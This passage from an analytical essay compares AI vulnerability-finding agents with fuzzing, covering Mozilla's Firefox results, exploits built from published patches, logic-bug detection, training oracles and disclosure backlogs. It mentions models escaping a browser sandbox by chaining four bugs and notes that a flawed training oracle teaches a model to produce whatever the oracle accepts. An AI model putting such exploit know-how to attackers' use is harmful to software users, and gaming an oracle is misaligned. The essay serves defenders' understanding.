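This is a serious problem for the analogy, because fuzzing gave both attackers and defenders crashes, but attackers still had to do most of the remaining work themselves. The Firefox result may overstate the danger, since an exploit in the shell does not have to escape the browser's sandbox. Mythos Preview did escape a browser's sandbox in another case, by combining four vulnerabilities. But it could not write a working exploit for a memory bug it had found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart.

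Some of Mozilla's existing defences worked against the models. Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the objects from which other JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Instead of fixing each bug separately, Mozilla froze the prototypes in Firefox's privileged process by default. According to Mozilla's logs, the models tried many times to escape this way and failed every time. An attacker might still find another route, but this kind of defence works even when nobody knows which bugs are left. One of Ptacek's friends at a large software company likewise expects layered defences to keep exploits difficult even when bugs are easy to find.

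Exploits can also help defenders. If syzbot's report on the Binder bug had included a working exploit, the danger would have been much harder to overlook.

### Published patches

Agents can also work out a bug from its patch, as Ben Hawkes did with the libwebp bug. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can write exploits for vulnerabilities that are known but not yet widely patched. If this becomes routine, whenever developers publish a fix, attackers will race to exploit the bug before users install the update.

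Ordinary fuzzers can't extract information from a patch, so their history is little guide to races between attackers studying a patch and users installing it. Slow delivery of patches was already dangerous when the attackers were human, and faster reading of patches can only increase the danger. Keeping source code secret won't prevent this if Ptacek is right that agents can work directly from a program's machine code.

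### Guessing what the code should do

Fuzzers can't detect most logic bugs until someone writes down a rule to check. Agents seem able to guess some of these rules. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic told Ptacek that he runs the same short prompt on every source file of a project, then asks the model in a second pass to verify each report. This process found an SQL injection flaw in the publishing software Ghost, which lets an attacker insert their own commands into a database query. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the network software HAProxy, wrote in the discussion under LWN's *Firefox* (2026) that the few Mythos reports he had seen showed the tool could find complex logic bugs.

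Another reader there suggested that this is because a language model has seen so much code that it can notice when a program does something no sensible person would have wanted. A formal proof checks code only against its specification, so it misses mistakes in the specification itself. A language model may recognise, for example, that customers shouldn't be able to read each other's invoices, even if no document forbids it.

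Such a guess is a weaker check than a sanitizer, since an unusual design can be intentional. Ptacek puts the success rate of Carlini's two passes at almost 100%, but the second pass is also a model's judgement, and he gives no separate figure for logic bugs. The same doubt applies to most findings from Unit 42's NOVA. Agents can search for bugs that fuzzers could not recognise, but methods for confirming these bugs have not improved as much.

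### A search that improves with each model

AFL starts nearly from scratch on every program. It collects inputs that reach new code in one program, but a corpus of JPEG files is no use for fuzzing a database. Engineers can transfer dictionaries or file formats between similar programs, and they improve the fuzzer from time to time, but the search doesn't build up knowledge of the kinds of mistakes programmers make.

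A language model brings such knowledge to every program. Ptacek points out that models have learned the documented types of bug, the known ways to exploit them, and how the parts of large open-source projects fit together. Mozilla found that a better model improved its whole system by proposing better candidates, writing better test cases and explaining the bugs better. Replacing the model took almost no work.

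If models keep improving, bug discoveries may not settle at a new steady rate as they did after fuzzing. Suppose a program has 1,000 bugs and the current model can find 100 of them. Once developers fix those, the model finds only bugs introduced by recent changes. A better model that can detect 300 of the original bugs then finds the other 200, causing a second surge. The surges end only when models stop improving or few old bugs remain.

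Because learned agents improve through new models, access to those models also matters more. Anyone could use AFL from the day of its release, whereas Anthropic gave selected defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. That head start may be short, since Ptacek expects open-weight models from China, which anyone can download and run, to have the same abilities about nine months after the leading models.

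New models may not explain most of the progress so far. Readers on LWN objected that Mozilla had not run Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same code under the same conditions. Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, but Mozilla built its own system before the much larger search with Mythos Preview.

### Does a good oracle make models better?

An oracle helps an agent during a search by rejecting its wrong guesses. It could also help developers train a better model, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Ptacek wrote in February that vulnerability research might be the software problem best suited to language models. Willison (2026) quotes his reasons in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, a collection of weblog posts that opens with Ptacek's essay. They include "closed loops", in which every attempt gets a clear response, and the huge stock of public examples.

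Fuzzing has supplied some of the material for such loops. ARVO, a research dataset, rebuilds old OSS-Fuzz bugs so that anyone can run the vulnerable and fixed versions of a program on the input that triggers the bug. In CyberGym, a benchmark built from similar records, an agent receives the vulnerable code and a description of the bug, and has to write an input that triggers it. The input counts if it crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one.

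The second condition, that the fix stops the crash, largely ensures that the agent has found the right bug. Without it, an agent could pass by triggering some other bug or a fault in the harness. The test does not measure whether the agent could have found the bug without a description, and a model may have seen the fix during training.

The same kind of automatic grading can train a model. In RLEF, a method that Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Meta published in 2024, a model writes a program, receives the results of some tests and tries again. It is rewarded if the final version passes a further set of tests, and training then makes it more likely to write programs like those that passed. A flawed oracle does more damage in training than in a search, because the model learns to produce whatever the oracle accepts.

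This doesn't show that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on OSS-Fuzz bugs. Carlini and colleagues say they "did not explicitly train" the model for its security skills, and that these emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, the large gain in those skills did not require a security oracle. But tests are an oracle for ordinary programming, since a program either passes or fails them. Anthropic may have used such tests to improve the model's coding, in which case oracles would have contributed indirectly to its security skills. Carlini and colleagues do not say how they achieved the general improvements.

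Tarreau explains part of the pattern differently. He suspects that the tools work best on C, PHP, JavaScript and Python because models have seen so much code in these languages, and less well on newer ones such as Rust and Zig. Testing models on a rare language with excellent sanitizers could separate the two explanations. If oracles matter most, models trained with them should improve quickly in that language despite the lack of examples.

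### An early burst in each codebase

OSS-Fuzz found bugs far more often in a project's first fuzzing sessions than in later ones. If agents follow this pattern, the first thorough search of a codebase will find many bugs, and later searches with the same model will find far fewer. The prediction fails if a second search with the same model and budget finds about as many new bugs as the first.

Firefox has clearly had the burst. Mozilla fixed 258 security bugs in 2025, according to its monthly figures, which Willison lists. It fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April, so it fixed 64% more in April alone than in all of 2025.

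It is less clear that a decline has followed. Mozilla wrote in May that it still had more bugs to find. In its July advisory for Firefox 153, it credited outsiders with finding several high-impact vulnerabilities, including a sandbox escape (Mozilla (2026)). The advisory for Firefox 154 still includes a group of internally found bugs rated high (Mozilla (2026)). These advisories do not settle the question, because one entry can stand for more than a hundred bugs and some of the bugs may be new. AISLE's count of new OpenSSL vulnerabilities did fall between January and April 2026, but the numbers are small and depend on when OpenSSL publishes.

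Mozilla plans to have agents check every change as developers submit it. As with OSS-Fuzz, most findings should then be recent regressions. If the agents keep finding mostly old bugs, either the first searches missed many of them or the newer models are much better at finding them.

### Faster progress where an oracle exists

If oracles drive agents' progress, agents should improve faster on memory-safety bugs than on logic bugs. The results so far fit this prediction, but they are biased because the rise from 2 to 181 exploits and the results on OSS-Fuzz projects both concern failures that a machine can check. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory-safety bugs partly because these are easy to verify and partly because their team had experience with them. Agents could have improved just as fast on logic bugs without anyone measuring it.

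A fair test would need logic bugs that people had confirmed, plus similar-looking correct programs, so that a model couldn't score well by reporting a flaw in every program. If successive models improved as quickly on this test as on CyberGym, the prediction would be wrong. The findings in Ghost and the reports Tarreau saw show that agents can find logic bugs, but not how fast they are improving.

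### Repair as the limit

Both fuzzing services found bugs faster than some maintainers could fix them. According to LWN, a developer named Gaynor said in an earlier discussion that OSS-Fuzz had disclosed more than 100 security bugs after 90 days passed without a fix. He had picked one ImageMagick bug at random and found it still present in a supported version of Ubuntu.

Anthropic now describes the same limit for agents. By 22 May 2026, it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that progress depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch them. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reports 1,726 validated findings, so checking was a bottleneck before repair began.

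*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes a total of 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed in 281 open-source projects. Maintainers had patched 97 of these vulnerabilities, or 6%, as far as Anthropic knew. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it odd that so few had patches and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details that would let others check its data.

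The low share of bugs patched is less surprising if many reports had only just arrived. Anthropic had announced the project 45 days earlier, and the median use-after-free bug in the Linux kernel takes 48 days to fix. But at 97 patches in 45 days, maintainers would fix about 590 of the 1,596 bugs in nine months, which is how long Ptacek expects open-weight models to take to catch up. Anyone could then run a similar search, with 63% of the bugs still open. The pace will probably rise as maintainers work through the reports, unless new reports take up their time.

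Tarreau wrote that the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week around 2024, and five to ten a day in early 2026. Most of the recent reports were correct, and the list had to bring in more maintainers. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor fears that triage could fall so far behind that teams end up fixing a random sample of the bugs. Teams that try to fix every bug one by one may avoid this, but they have no time left for other work, such as changes that would remove whole types of bug.

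Firefox is the main counterexample. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, which Mozilla says took long days over several months. Money and staff can therefore raise the limit on repair, at least for a while. The prediction would fail more generally if volunteer projects began to fix valid reports as fast as they received them, perhaps with patches written by agents. By early August, maintainers had merged nine kernel patches from syzbot's agent, too few to suggest that this has happened.
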